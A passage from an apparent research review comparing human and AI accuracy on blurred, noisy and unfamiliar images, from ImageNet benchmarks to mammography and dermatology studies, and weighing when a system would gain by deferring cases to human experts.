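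Geirhos and colleagues had argued against testing people online, where researchers can't control the screen, the viewing distance or the volunteer's attention. Poor conditions usually lower people's scores, so they are unlikely to explain a human lead and are a better reason to doubt results in which people lose.

Models overtook people only on very degraded pictures. For one kind of noise, the three best models passed human accuracy only after more than about 85% of the visual information was gone. With noise like this, a system using one of those models would do better to defer the moderately degraded pictures to a person and handle the very degraded ones itself.

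A small amount of retraining also narrowed the gap. Shen and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on roughly 12,000 photographs, and its score relative to people rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur, which makes a picture look as if it was taken through frosted glass. A clinic that knows its camera produces a certain kind of blur may need to defer to experts less often if it adds that blur to the training data.

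### Where newer models stand

The 2026 analysis of the Geirhos pictures covers only older models, so evidence about newer systems must come from other tests. LAION-C, a test of artificial distortions by Li and colleagues, is the closest in method. They tested 19 university students in a dark room and gave them 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, more than ten times as long as in the earlier experiments. They compared the students' 11,400 answers with those of 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on some of the pictures.

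The best models did much better than the best person when patches or shapes covered part of the object, and when the brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern. People and models did about equally well on pictures rebuilt from small tiles, pictures with shifted horizontal strips, and pictures redrawn as bent vertical lines. People beat every model when the vertical-line distortion was strongest, and beat most models on the tiles and strips.

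These comparisons match the best person with the best model separately for each condition. A clinic can't change models whenever the distortion changes, and no single model is likely to do as well on every distortion as the best model for each. One large model in the study got 99.8% of the clean photographs right but scored 88.2% on the brightness checkerboard and 24.6% on pictures covered with patches.

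Pictures that cause errors in vision-language models often don't look especially bad. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models, which anyone can download, on questions about pictures altered in 133 ways. On one set of questions, a mild glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by less than 2. Resampling a picture to a different size lowered some models' accuracy by more than 30 points. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score fell from 86.7% on familiar items to 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets of novel ones.

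These figures are all accuracy drops, so they can't show whether a person would have done better. But they suggest that a picture's appearance doesn't reliably indicate when a model needs help. A nurse asked to flag "bad pictures" would probably pick the dark one and miss the resized one.

A system could instead ask the model which pictures it is likely to get wrong. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 33 models to predict their accuracy before answering any questions. Most of the open models overestimated how much blur would reduce their accuracy, so a system that relied on their predictions would send experts many blurred pictures that the model could read. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted the effect of degraded images much better, but for both, the average drop in other models' accuracy was still a slightly better predictor.

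The open models were also poor at predicting which of two kinds of task they would do worse on. Their predictions were right only 52% of the time, so handing over the tasks that a model predicts it will do worst on is barely better than choosing at random. The probabilities that the models gave to their own answers were more informative, even with only five questions of each kind and nobody marking the answers, which is encouraging for deferral based on confidence.

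Human scores can also become outdated as a benchmark within weeks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares how well models and people tell real portraits from artificial ones. In June 2026, the best of 14 models were level with adults in their twenties and thirties. About a month later, the researchers added five newly released models and found that models had overtaken young adults. Spotting artificial faces is a different skill from reading a blurred photograph, but a clinic's comparison of its doctors with its software last year may no longer hold after an upgrade.

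### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80% of a set of noisy pictures correctly. The human advantage is zero, so deferring to the person on every picture would not improve accuracy. It might still help to defer on the pictures that the model gets wrong and the person gets right, such as the dogs if the model fails on dogs and the person fails on boats.

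Error consistency measures how far two decision-makers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If their accuracies are p and q, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For two people or models at 80%, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the agreement that researchers actually observe:

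κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items, 0 if their mistakes overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less.

This also limits how much deferral can raise accuracy. If a person and a model both have accuracy p, the share of images that each gets right and the other gets wrong works out to p(1 − p)(1 − κ). A perfect rule for choosing between them would raise accuracy by that amount. The table assumes 80% accuracy for both and takes two of its κ values from Geirhos and colleagues (2021).

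| Second decision-maker | κ | Best possible accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| One that makes exactly the same mistakes | 1 | 80% |
| A similar network (ResNet-50 with VGG-16, on sketches) | 0.74 | 84.2% |
| A person (with CLIP, averaged over 17 sets) | 0.28 | 91.5% |
| One whose mistakes are unrelated | 0 | 96% |
| One that never fails on the same item | −0.25 | 100% |

CLIP made the most human-like mistakes of the 52 models on this measure, so the potential gain from pairing a person with any other equally accurate model would be larger. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same pictures, possibly because they have learned the same shortcuts. A person may therefore be a more useful second opinion than another network, even one that is just as accurate.

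Greater accuracy has not always made models' mistakes more like people's. On LAION-C, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on older pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that people's mistakes matched each other's more closely than any model's mistakes matched people's. So deferring to people on well-chosen cases could still improve accuracy even after people have lost their average advantage.

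It is hard to identify which cases to defer to people, and the model's confidence helped little with this in the earlier experiment with online volunteers. Some of the potential gain in the table may also be impossible to reach. A volunteer who blinks or clicks the wrong button makes a mistake that the model doesn't share, which lowers κ, but no system could have predicted it. A low κ is useful only if the differences follow a pattern that a system can learn in advance, such as people being better on blurred outlines.

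### New photographs of familiar objects

New photographs can be novel inputs even when they are undamaged. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Although the categories were the same and the pictures were ordinary, models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set.

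Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five people on both sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They trained the five to use all 1,000 categories and accepted any answer that correctly described an object in the picture. The five were as accurate on the new photographs as on the old ones, while every model did worse on the new ones. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people were 4 points ahead of the best model on the original set and 10 points ahead on the new one.

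*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the new photographs were harder than their makers had intended. The models' fall in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for deferring to people on photographs from a new source than it first appeared. To match the difficulty of the two sets, the makers had asked online workers whether each picture showed the object in its label, and had used the share who said yes. With only a few workers per picture, some pictures got a high share by luck, so the new set included pictures that were less clear than their shares suggested. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained.

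The scoring was also a problem, because ImageNet gives each photograph one correct label, even if it shows a desk with a keyboard, a mug and a lamp on it. A model that answers "mug" is marked wrong if the label is "desk". Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues found in *Re-assessing ImageNet* (2024) that ImageNetV2 has a different share of pictures with several possible labels, and that this explains most of the fall in scores. Both reanalyses suggest that models handled the new photographs better than their raw scores indicated, but the two explanations may overlap, so their effects shouldn't simply be added together.

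Neither reanalysis removes the 10-point human advantage. Both concern the models' accuracy drop, whereas Shankar and colleagues compared people and models on the same photographs, with scoring that already accepted several answers. If the new pictures were harder than intended, people still handled them better than the models did. The reanalyses do raise the possibility that people did better because the pictures were less clear, rather than because the models couldn't cope with a new source. If so, a detector of new sources would be detecting the wrong property. The comparison also covers only models from 2020 and earlier.

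### What more time and more training would change

Most of the people in these experiments had a fifth of a second to look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how much difference that makes. They showed 24 people computer-generated objects, either upright or turned to an odd angle, and asked them to choose between two names. The results for the turned objects were:

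| Who looked | Accuracy on turned objects |
|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |

People scored 9 points below Gemini 1.5 Flash when they saw the picture for 150 milliseconds, and about a point above it when they had no time limit and took about two seconds on average. Viewing time alone could therefore make people look like a bad choice or a slightly good one. As Ollikka and colleagues point out, Geirhos and colleagues used a 200-millisecond view in their 2021 comparison. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledged that people might have done better with more time.

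The table is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the turned pictures for having fooled another network. On the other half, people were still close to 100%, and the best of the five vision networks got 82%. Extra time also helps more with some images than others. A person can work out what a chair looks like from below, but can't recover detail that blur has removed. The students in the LAION-C experiment had 2.5 seconds and still did much worse than the best models on covered objects.

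The brief-view experiments probably underestimate the person who would receive a deferred case, because a radiologist or dermatologist normally has more than two seconds and can zoom in or adjust the contrast. The experiments may also overestimate that person, because people have a lifetime of practice with dogs and chairs, which no dermatologist has with melanomas, and a dermatologist will sometimes be wrong even on a perfect photograph. A volunteer can identify a chair from its blurred outline, but a mole's outline may not show whether it is malignant if the blur has hidden the detail inside it.

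The five people who learned ImageNet's categories are a little closer to experts, since they had trained for the task and saw the images without a mask. But they were still naming things they could check against clear examples, and their mistakes had no consequences. Their results show that training can make people reliable on new photographs, but not how reliable a doctor would be on new scans.

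A hospital or company can test its own staff and model on corrupted images instead of relying on these comparisons. It can take a few hundred cases with known answers, blur them or add noise, and give them to both at the usual working pace. Some researchers have run tests like this with medical images, including one in which radiologists read blurred mammograms. Such a test is much harder to run for a rare disease, because nobody can manufacture the cases.

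## Doctors and models on images from new clinics, cameras and patients

Medical studies compare doctors and models on images much like those used in clinics. The results are harder to interpret than those of laboratory tests because a new clinic can change the camera, the patients and the difficulty of the cases at the same time. Doctors often lose less accuracy than models on images from new clinics. Whether they are also more accurate than the models depends just as much on which doctors are tested and how accurate the models were to begin with.

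Most of the studies report each reader's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases the reader clears. A reader can raise one at the expense of the other by diagnosing disease more or less readily, so a fair comparison uses both or holds one fixed. For models, many studies also give the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a case as diseased.

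### Blurred mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) tested ten radiologists and two designs of neural network on 720 mammogram exams at nine levels of blur, from none to severe. The networks had learned from sharp images, so the blur was new to them. Each radiologist read each exam only once, at a random level, because seeing a sharp version first could affect how they read a blurred one. The researchers ran the networks on every exam at every level, and used a statistical model to estimate the readings that the radiologists hadn't made.

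The effect of blur depended on the type of lesion. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks and can be an early sign of breast cancer. Blur removes these specks, so both the radiologists and the networks got worse at distinguishing malignant cases from the rest. The radiologists' performance dropped under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks handled mild blur well but got worse when it was severe.

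Soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, spread over a larger area. Blur had almost no effect on how well the radiologists recognised malignant ones, but it made the networks worse at recognising them. Makino and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on a lesion's edges, which blur removes, while the radiologists looked at the bright area inside, which stays visible. If so, the networks may also do worse on images of women whose breasts are denser than those in the training set, because dense tissue often hides a lesion's edges even in a sharp image.

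The researchers then trained networks on blurred images, which removed nearly all of the performance loss on soft-tissue lesions. The blurred images therefore still contained enough information for the networks to learn to use. On microcalcifications, some of the loss remained, but it was smaller than the radiologists' loss. The radiologists were thus more robust to blur only when the networks had not been trained on it.

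The study measured how far apart each reader's answers were for malignant and non-malignant cases, rather than how many were right, so it doesn't show how large any human advantage in accuracy is. It also included only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions. But it does suggest a problem with deferring to humans whenever an input is novel. A detector can flag a blurred mammogram, but whether a radiologist would handle the blur better than the model depends on the type of lesion, which nobody knows until someone has read the image.

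Blur may also be a milder problem than a change of source. In *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening*, Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues (2020) tested the same two designs and found that a fixed amount of blur lowered the better one's AUC from 0.91 to 0.87. Both designs scored only about 0.57 on independent mammograms in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*. Neither comparison included doctors, but a score of 0.57 is little better than guessing and would be easy for them to beat.

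### Photographs that patients took themselves

Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, tested Model Dermatology, a program that can name 184 skin conditions and had matched dermatologists on hospital photographs. They used 1,282 photographs from a Reddit forum about melanoma. The forum's members had taken the photographs themselves, and 495 were of inadequate quality. Six general physicians diagnosed the same photographs and could list up to three possible conditions for each.

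| Measure | Photo quality | Program | Physicians | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | Adequate | 43.2% | 35.8% | −7.4 points |
| First choice correct | Inadequate | 32.9% | 38.4% | +5.5 points |
| Correct condition among three choices | Adequate | 71.3% | 52.7% | −18.6 points |
| Correct condition among three choices | Inadequate | 60.8% | 53.3% | −7.5 points |

These figures support sending the poor photographs to a physician if a clinic needs a single answer, but not if it wants a short list of possibilities to investigate, because the program's list was still more likely to contain the right condition.

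The physicians' steady accuracy is less impressive than it looks. They were right little more than a third of the time even on good photographs, so poor image quality may not have been what limited them. The poor photographs also showed different lesions, more of which may have been easy for people to diagnose. A vote by five specialists, rather than biopsies, determined the correct answers, and specialists may make the same guess as other doctors when a picture is unclear.

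Poor photographs mainly made the program less likely to classify a lesion as malignant. At its more sensitive setting, it caught 53% of suspected cancers in the poor photographs, compared with 74% in the good ones, but it also raised fewer false alarms. Its AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.81 to 0.78, so a lower threshold for poor photographs might recover some of the missed cancers without a doctor's help. These figures are rough because the poor photographs included only 38 suspected cancers. Across all the photographs, the physicians' first choices caught 30% of suspected cancers and cleared 91% of the other lesions, while the program at its stricter setting caught 45% and cleared 92%.

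Dermatologists did better than the program, by 13.6 percentage points, on a different set of patients' photographs. The program's first choice was right for 46.5% of 340 pictures from a teledermatology service, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists. The dermatologists' figure comes from an earlier study, so they may have worked under different conditions.

Han and colleagues attribute the program's poor result to conditions it had no label for. These appeared in 35 pictures, or 10.3% of the set, which the program was bound to get wrong. But even if it had got all 35 right, its score would have risen only to 56.8%, so they can't be the whole explanation. Poor picture quality, which the paper also discusses, may account for some of the remaining gap.

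### Skin pictures from other hospitals and countries

In 2018 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration held a contest for programs that diagnose pigmented skin lesions. Teams from 77 laboratories trained 139 algorithms on 10,015 pictures taken through a magnifying lens. Researchers compared these algorithms with 511 human readers, who sorted batches of 30 pictures into seven diagnoses. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 316 of the 1,511 test pictures came from new sources in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina.

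The 27 readers with more than ten years' experience trailed the three best algorithms by 11.4% on pictures from familiar sources and by 3.6% on pictures from new ones. The algorithms' lead was about 8 points smaller on the new pictures, so the experts were more robust to the change, but sending those pictures to an expert would still have lowered accuracy.

The three winners were much better than most entries, though. Across the whole test they averaged 25.4 correct diagnoses per batch of 30, compared with 18.8 for the experts and 19.9 for the average algorithm. The gap per batch is larger than either percentage above, so the researchers probably weighted the pictures differently in the two calculations. If an average algorithm lost as much accuracy on images from new sources as the winners did, it may well have done worse than the experts on them. All of these algorithms are eight years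 old.

Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the winner of the collaboration's 2020 contest on 1,571 lesions from new patients at seven German university hospitals. Dermatologists there photographed the lesions, which they suspected were melanoma, using four combinations of camera and lens, and recorded their own diagnosis after examining the patient. Pathologists then determined what each lesion was.

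| | Model | Dermatologists | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.2% | 73.4% | −18.8 points |
| Specificity | 67.3% | 82.8% | +15.5 points |
| Average of the two | 79.8% | 78.1% | −1.7 points |

The dermatologists and the AI were nearly equal on average, but the written diagnoses probably understate the dermatologists' performance. A dermatologist who mistakenly wrote "not melanoma" had still found the lesion suspicious enough to send to a pathologist, so the cancer didn't go unnoticed. A doctor who receives a deferred case can also send a suspicious lesion to a pathologist.

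Results also varied widely between hospitals, despite the near-tie overall. The model's average of sensitivity and specificity was higher than the dermatologists' at five of the seven hospitals and about a point lower at another. At the remaining one, which the paper calls hospital 3, the model scored 61.5% and the dermatologists 75.8%. Camera setup had no statistically significant link to the model's accuracy, so a detector that flagged unfamiliar cameras might have missed hospital 3, where deferring to the dermatologists would have helped most.

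Dermatologists also did better on palms and soles, scoring 79.8% against the model's 64.9%. This supports the rule against using DERM, the NHS skin cancer program, on those parts of the body, although there were few such lesions. On the head and neck, the model led by almost 12 points.

Each dermatologist also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the ratings were a good guide to whether the dermatologist or the model should decide. At the lowest rating, the dermatologists scored 50.8%, about chance, while the model scored 75.4%. At the highest, they scored 89.9% and the model scored 82.0%. A dermatologist who is unsure about an unusual lesion may therefore do better to accept the model's answer or order a biopsy than to rely on a guess.

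### Mammography models in another country

In 2016 and 2017, 126 teams competed to detect breast cancer in mammograms from Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare provider in Washington State. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, 2020) combined the best entries into a single model and tested it on other women in Washington, then on women in Stockholm. Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (*External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, 2022) tested the same model in Los Angeles on a more ethnically varied group of women.

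In each place, the researchers set the model's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the local radiologists'. Both therefore caught the same share of cancers, and whichever had the higher specificity raised fewer false alarms.

| Place | Shared sensitivity | Model's specificity | Radiologists' specificity | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (familiar) | 85.9% | 76.1% | 90.5% | +14.4 points |
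| Stockholm (new) | 77.1% | 92.5% | 96.7% | +4.2 points |
| Los Angeles (new) | 82.6% | 69.7% | 93.0% | +23.3 points |

Both moves were domain shifts, but the human advantage shrank in Stockholm and grew in Los Angeles. Schaffter and colleagues think the Swedish mammograms were easier. Women there waited longer between screenings, which presumably gave tumours more time to grow. The sensitivity target was also lower, which makes high specificity easier to reach. Images can be new to a model without being harder for it. A detector that flagged the Stockholm mammograms as novel would have sent radiologists the cases where their advantage was smallest.

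The radiologists also outperformed the model in Washington, where the inputs were not novel. A hospital choosing between them and this model would want the radiologists to read every mammogram, so novelty would matter little to its decision.

The model was more useful combined with a radiologist, at least in the first tests. When Schaffter and colleagues added the radiologist's opinion to the model's inputs, specificity rose above the radiologist's own, from 90.5% to 92.0% in Washington and from 96.7% to 98.5% in Stockholm. In Los Angeles, Hsu and colleagues found that the combination did no better than the radiologists. Among women who had already had breast cancer, it caught 59.6% of cancers, while the radiologists caught 85.0%. Its results were also weaker for Hispanic women. A previous cancer is usually in the patient's record, so a hospital could send mammograms from women who have had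 one to a radiologist without a novelty detector.

Another model from the same period did beat human readers. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), by Scott Mayer McKinney of Google Health and colleagues, tested it on British and American mammograms. According to HealthDay's *AI system outperforms radiologists in breast cancer prediction* (2020), it produced fewer false positives than the readers, by 5.7 percentage points in the US and 1.2 in the UK, and fewer false negatives, by 9.4 and 2.7 points. DeepMind (2020) describes a separate experiment in which the system learned only from British women's mammograms before reading American ones, and HealthDay reports that it generalised. The choice of model mattered more than the change of country, since the contest model trailed radiologists even on familiar images and this one led them in both countries.

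In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Google's system on 115,973 women at five NHS screening services and compared it with the first of the two people who normally read each mammogram. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, 10.4 points more than the first reader's 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers also counted cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which might not have been visible at the time of screening.

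This is strong evidence that a current system can match or beat a specialist on ordinary mammograms, but weaker evidence about unusual ones. The study left out women with breast implants, incomplete or non-standard sets of images, and images too poor to diagnose from, so it doesn't show how well the system or the specialist would do on them. These are among the cases that such a system would hand back to people.

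### Moving the threshold instead of deferring

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system on new mammograms at 12 sites in London, without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. At one of the two screening services, the system flagged 11.3% of women to be recalled for more tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, it flagged 12.3%, compared with 5.3%.

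The model's AUC on the new images was 0.98, the same as on the older ones, so it still ranked women with cancer above women without it. Only its threshold was wrong. After about two weeks the researchers raised it, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The second was still about twice the human rate, so raising the threshold only partly solved the problem.

Newer equipment seems to have been part of the cause. In the earlier test at five services, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine by the same manufacturer. A novelty detector could have flagged every mammogram from the newer machine and sent it to a person. Adjusting the system's threshold for that machine would take much less staff time and keep the benefit of a system that catches more cancers than the first reader.

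A shift of this kind may also explain an odd result in the review by Salinas and colleagues, which pooled 19 studies of skin cancer diagnosis. Some studies tested a model on held-back images from the same source as its training data, and others used images from a new source. Models had higher sensitivity and lower specificity on images from new sources, as would happen if they were quicker to classify images as cancer. Heinlein and colleagues saw something similar in Germany, where a threshold meant to catch 85% of melanomas caught 92%.

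Dermatologists in the pooled studies had about the same sensitivity on both kinds of test, and higher specificity on pictures from new sources. Their advantage over the models therefore grew in specificity and shrank in sensitivity. A new source can't itself make dermatologists better at reading pictures, so the studies that used new sources probably had easier benign lesions or better readers. The reviewers also added this comparison after planning the review and show its results only in graphs, so it is weak evidence about robustness.

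A new threshold can't help when the model no longer ranks cases well. At hospital 3 in the German study, the model's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.92 elsewhere, so no threshold would have made it as good there as at the other hospitals. Before handing a new clinic's cases to doctors, it is worth checking whether the problem is the model's threshold or its ranking. Recall rates are available within weeks, but calculating an AUC requires confirmed diagnoses, which take longer.

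### Wrist X-rays and the size of the training set

The case for deferring to people on novel inputs would be strongest if they matched a model on familiar images and beat it on new ones, but few studies show this pattern. *AI for detection, classification and prediction of loss of alignment* (Oude Nijhuis, Dankelman and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI for wrist fractures, describes one that does, by Blüthgen and colleagues (2020). Radiologists did about as well as the software on X-rays from the original source. They did better than the software on X-rays from elsewhere, where the AUC of its two versions fell from about 0.95 to 0.88.

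That software had trained on only 524 X-rays. A 2018 model by Lindsey and colleagues trained on 31,490 and had an AUC of 0.967 on familiar X-rays and 0.975 on an external set. Two studies can't show that the larger training set caused the difference, but the comparison fits the argument that broader training removes some of the human advantage.

The review also describes a case in which radiologists' performance fell more than a model's. Raisuddin and colleagues (2021) gave both an ordinary set and a difficult set of wrist X-rays. The model's sensitivity fell from 97% on the ordinary set to 60% on the difficult one. The radiologists did better than the model on the ordinary set but only about as well on the difficult one, so deferring to them on just the difficult X-rays would have used them where they had the least to add.

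### General practitioners, specialists and pairs of readers

A doctor may beat a model on new images by being less affected by the change, or simply by being a better diagnostician everywhere. Studies that recruit different kinds of doctor give very different answers about the second. Salinas and colleagues sorted the skin cancer studies by the doctors' experience:

| Doctors | Sensitivity: models / doctors | Specificity: models / doctors | Human advantage (sensitivity, specificity) |
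|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 92.5% / 64.6% | 66.5% / 72.8% | −27.9, +6.3 points |
| Less experienced dermatologists | 85.4% / 76.4% | 78.5% / 67.1% | −9.0, −11.4 points |
| Expert dermatologists | 86.3% / 84.2% | 78.4% / 74.4% | −2.1, −4.0 points |

The models differ from row to row because each group of doctors appeared in different studies. Even so, the gap in sensitivity between generalists and experts is about 20 points. In the 2018 contest, new image sources narrowed the experts' deficit by only 8 points. A clinic could therefore gain more by sending a case to a better doctor than by getting better at detecting unfamiliar images. None of the studies of generalists used images from a new source, so the review doesn't show whether generalists handle new sources better than models do.

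Radiologists' performance varies just as much. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2022 Korean study in which five breast specialists and five general radiologists read 200 mammograms. The model's AUC was 0.915, while the specialists averaged 0.813 and the general radiologists 0.684. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, the radiologists' specificity was 77.6% and the model's was 93.0%, at similar sensitivity. In Stockholm, radiologists had a specificity of 96.7%. A model with 93.0% specificity could therefore look far better than the doctors at one hospital and somewhat worse than those at another.

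The doctors' advantage can also depend on how many of them read the image. In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram and agree on a decision. Together they caught 83.9% of cancers with a specificity of 98.5%, compared with 77.1% and 96.7% for the first reader alone. At matching sensitivity, the best single entry in the American contest trailed the first reader by 8.7 points of specificity and the pair by 17.3. Adding the combined model to the pair's decision did not improve the results. Deferring to two radiologists costs more than deferring to one, but here it about doubled the advantage in specificity over the best single entry.

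### What the doctor knows beyond the picture

An earlier study by Han's group shows how much the result can depend on whether the doctor has seen the patient. *Assessment of deep neural networks* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2020) tested an earlier version of the group's skin program at a Seoul hospital that had supplied none of the training pictures. It compared the program with the 65 physicians who had treated the patients and written down a diagnosis before the biopsy, and with 44 dermatologists who saw only photographs of some of the same cases.

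| Doctors | Sensitivity: program / doctors | Specificity: program / doctors | Human advantage (sensitivity, specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patient | 62.7% / 70.2% | 90.0% / 95.6% | +7.5, +5.6 points |
| Dermatologists with photographs only | 66.9% / 65.8% | 87.4% / 85.7% | −1.1, −1.7 points |

Dermatologists who saw only the photographs did about as well as the program. Physicians who had seen the patients in person did clearly better, even though some had little experience. The most likely reason is that they could feel the lesion and ask about its history. However, the records contain only lesions that someone had decided to biopsy. A cancer that a physician had dismissed at once would not appear, so the physicians' true sensitivity may be lower.

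If a hospital defers a case by forwarding the photograph, it should expect results like those in the second row. To get the advantage in the first row, it has to bring the patient in, which costs much more than having a dermatologist look at a photograph for a few minutes. Even that doesn't guarantee an advantage, since the German dermatologists examined their patients in person and did only about as well as the model.

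In breast screening, a reader's most useful information besides the current images may be the woman's previous mammograms. Google's system uses only the current images. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier images to compare, the first human reader recalled 11.8%, and the system recalled 7.1% while finding slightly more cancers. Among women who had attended before, the system recalled more women than the reader did. A first visit puts the human reader at a disadvantage, even though a detector wouldn't flag it as novel to the model.

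### Darker skin

Few of these comparisons test performance on patients with dark skin, although many programs were trained on few images of it. Heinlein and colleagues had fewer than 25 lesions on the two darkest of the six standard skin types, too few to analyse. Among the other four types, the model had its highest AUC on the darkest (0.985) and its lowest on the lightest (0.865), while the dermatologists' accuracy was not clearly linked to skin type. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 study didn't examine darker skin in detail. Salinas and colleagues found that at least half of the studies they reviewed reused the same few training sets, which leaves out the same groups each time.

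Doctors may also be less accurate on patients with dark skin, as DERM's maker told NICE. If so, a model's lower accuracy on these patients doesn't show that a dermatologist would do better.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing their system with human readers to within 5 points requires 150 to 200 cancers in each group of women. Their study covered more than 115,000 women but included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. A dermatology service that sees few patients with dark skin would probably have to pool its records with many other hospitals to reach a similar number of cases.

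## Doctors and models on rare diseases and diseases absent from training

*Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* points out that a classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of labels is always wrong about a class that was absent from its training. A doctor can say "something else" without knowing what the disease is. About a tenth of the photographs in the earlier teledermatology test showed conditions that had no label.

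Language models have no such list and write their answers as text. Their training data may include a textbook or journal description of a disease even if it includes no patients with that disease. So a disease that is absent from a skin classifier's training data may be only rare in a language model's.

A common disease can also be an unseen class. Dermatologists see eczema every day, but it is an unseen class for a program trained only on tumours. A disease that affects one person in a million, by contrast, is new to almost everybody.

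### Scars and rashes in a skin cancer contest

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration added unseen classes to its yearly contest. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) describe the design and results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. Participants received 25,331 training pictures of eight kinds of lesion, including moles, melanoma and two other cancers. The 8,238 test pictures also included conditions outside those eight, which the algorithms had to put in a ninth category, "not trained", for which the organisers supplied no examples.

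Sixty-four teams entered 129 algorithms that worked from the pictures alone. Some teams prepared for the ninth category. The winners collected their own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, and another approach was to measure how evenly an algorithm spread its probabilities over the eight diseases. Even so, the top algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the pictures from this unseen category, and the best 25 averaged 11%, the rate expected from random choice among nine categories.

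When shown pictures of conditions absent from their training data, the best 25 algorithms classified 47.1% as malignant (32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma). Most of these pictures showed scars and harmless inflammation, and the algorithms labelled 44% of the scars as basal cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues think colour was the main cause of these errors, because basal cell carcinomas are pink and so were most of the unseen conditions. A clinic that relied on these classifications would biopsy nearly half of these patients unnecessarily.

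Eighteen dermatologists, each with at least two years of daily practice reading such pictures, classified 1,269 of the test pictures in batches of 30.

| Condition | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Best three algorithms | Human advantage over the best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 56% | 76% | 76% | −20 points |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% | −21 points |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% | −8 points |
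| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% | +3 points |
| Unseen classes | 26% | 6% | 1% | +25 points |

This is some of the clearest evidence that doctors do better than models on one kind of novel input. Sending dermatologists only the pictures from the unseen classes would have raised accuracy, but sending them every picture would have lowered it, because on the whole test the best algorithm averaged about 19 correct answers per batch and the dermatologists about 16.

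The dermatologists were still wrong about three quarters of the time on conditions they treat routinely. The test was probably harder than clinical practice because they saw one magnified picture of each lesion instead of the patient, and had practised on 90 training pictures, none of which showed an unseen class. But to be marked correct, they only had to choose the ninth category, not name the disease. The article doesn't report how often the dermatologists mistook these lesions for cancer, so it doesn't show how many needless biopsies they would have avoided.

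Deferral also requires the system to identify which cases to hand over, and here the signal was the ninth category. The best 25 algorithms gave that label to 11% of the unseen-class pictures and to 8% of the squamous cell carcinomas. A system that deferred whenever it chose that label would have kept about nine in ten of the unseen-class pictures, on which the dermatologists did better, and handed over some pictures of a disease it had been trained on. More accurate algorithms weren't better at this, and the best three recognised fewer unseen-class pictures than the average entry did.

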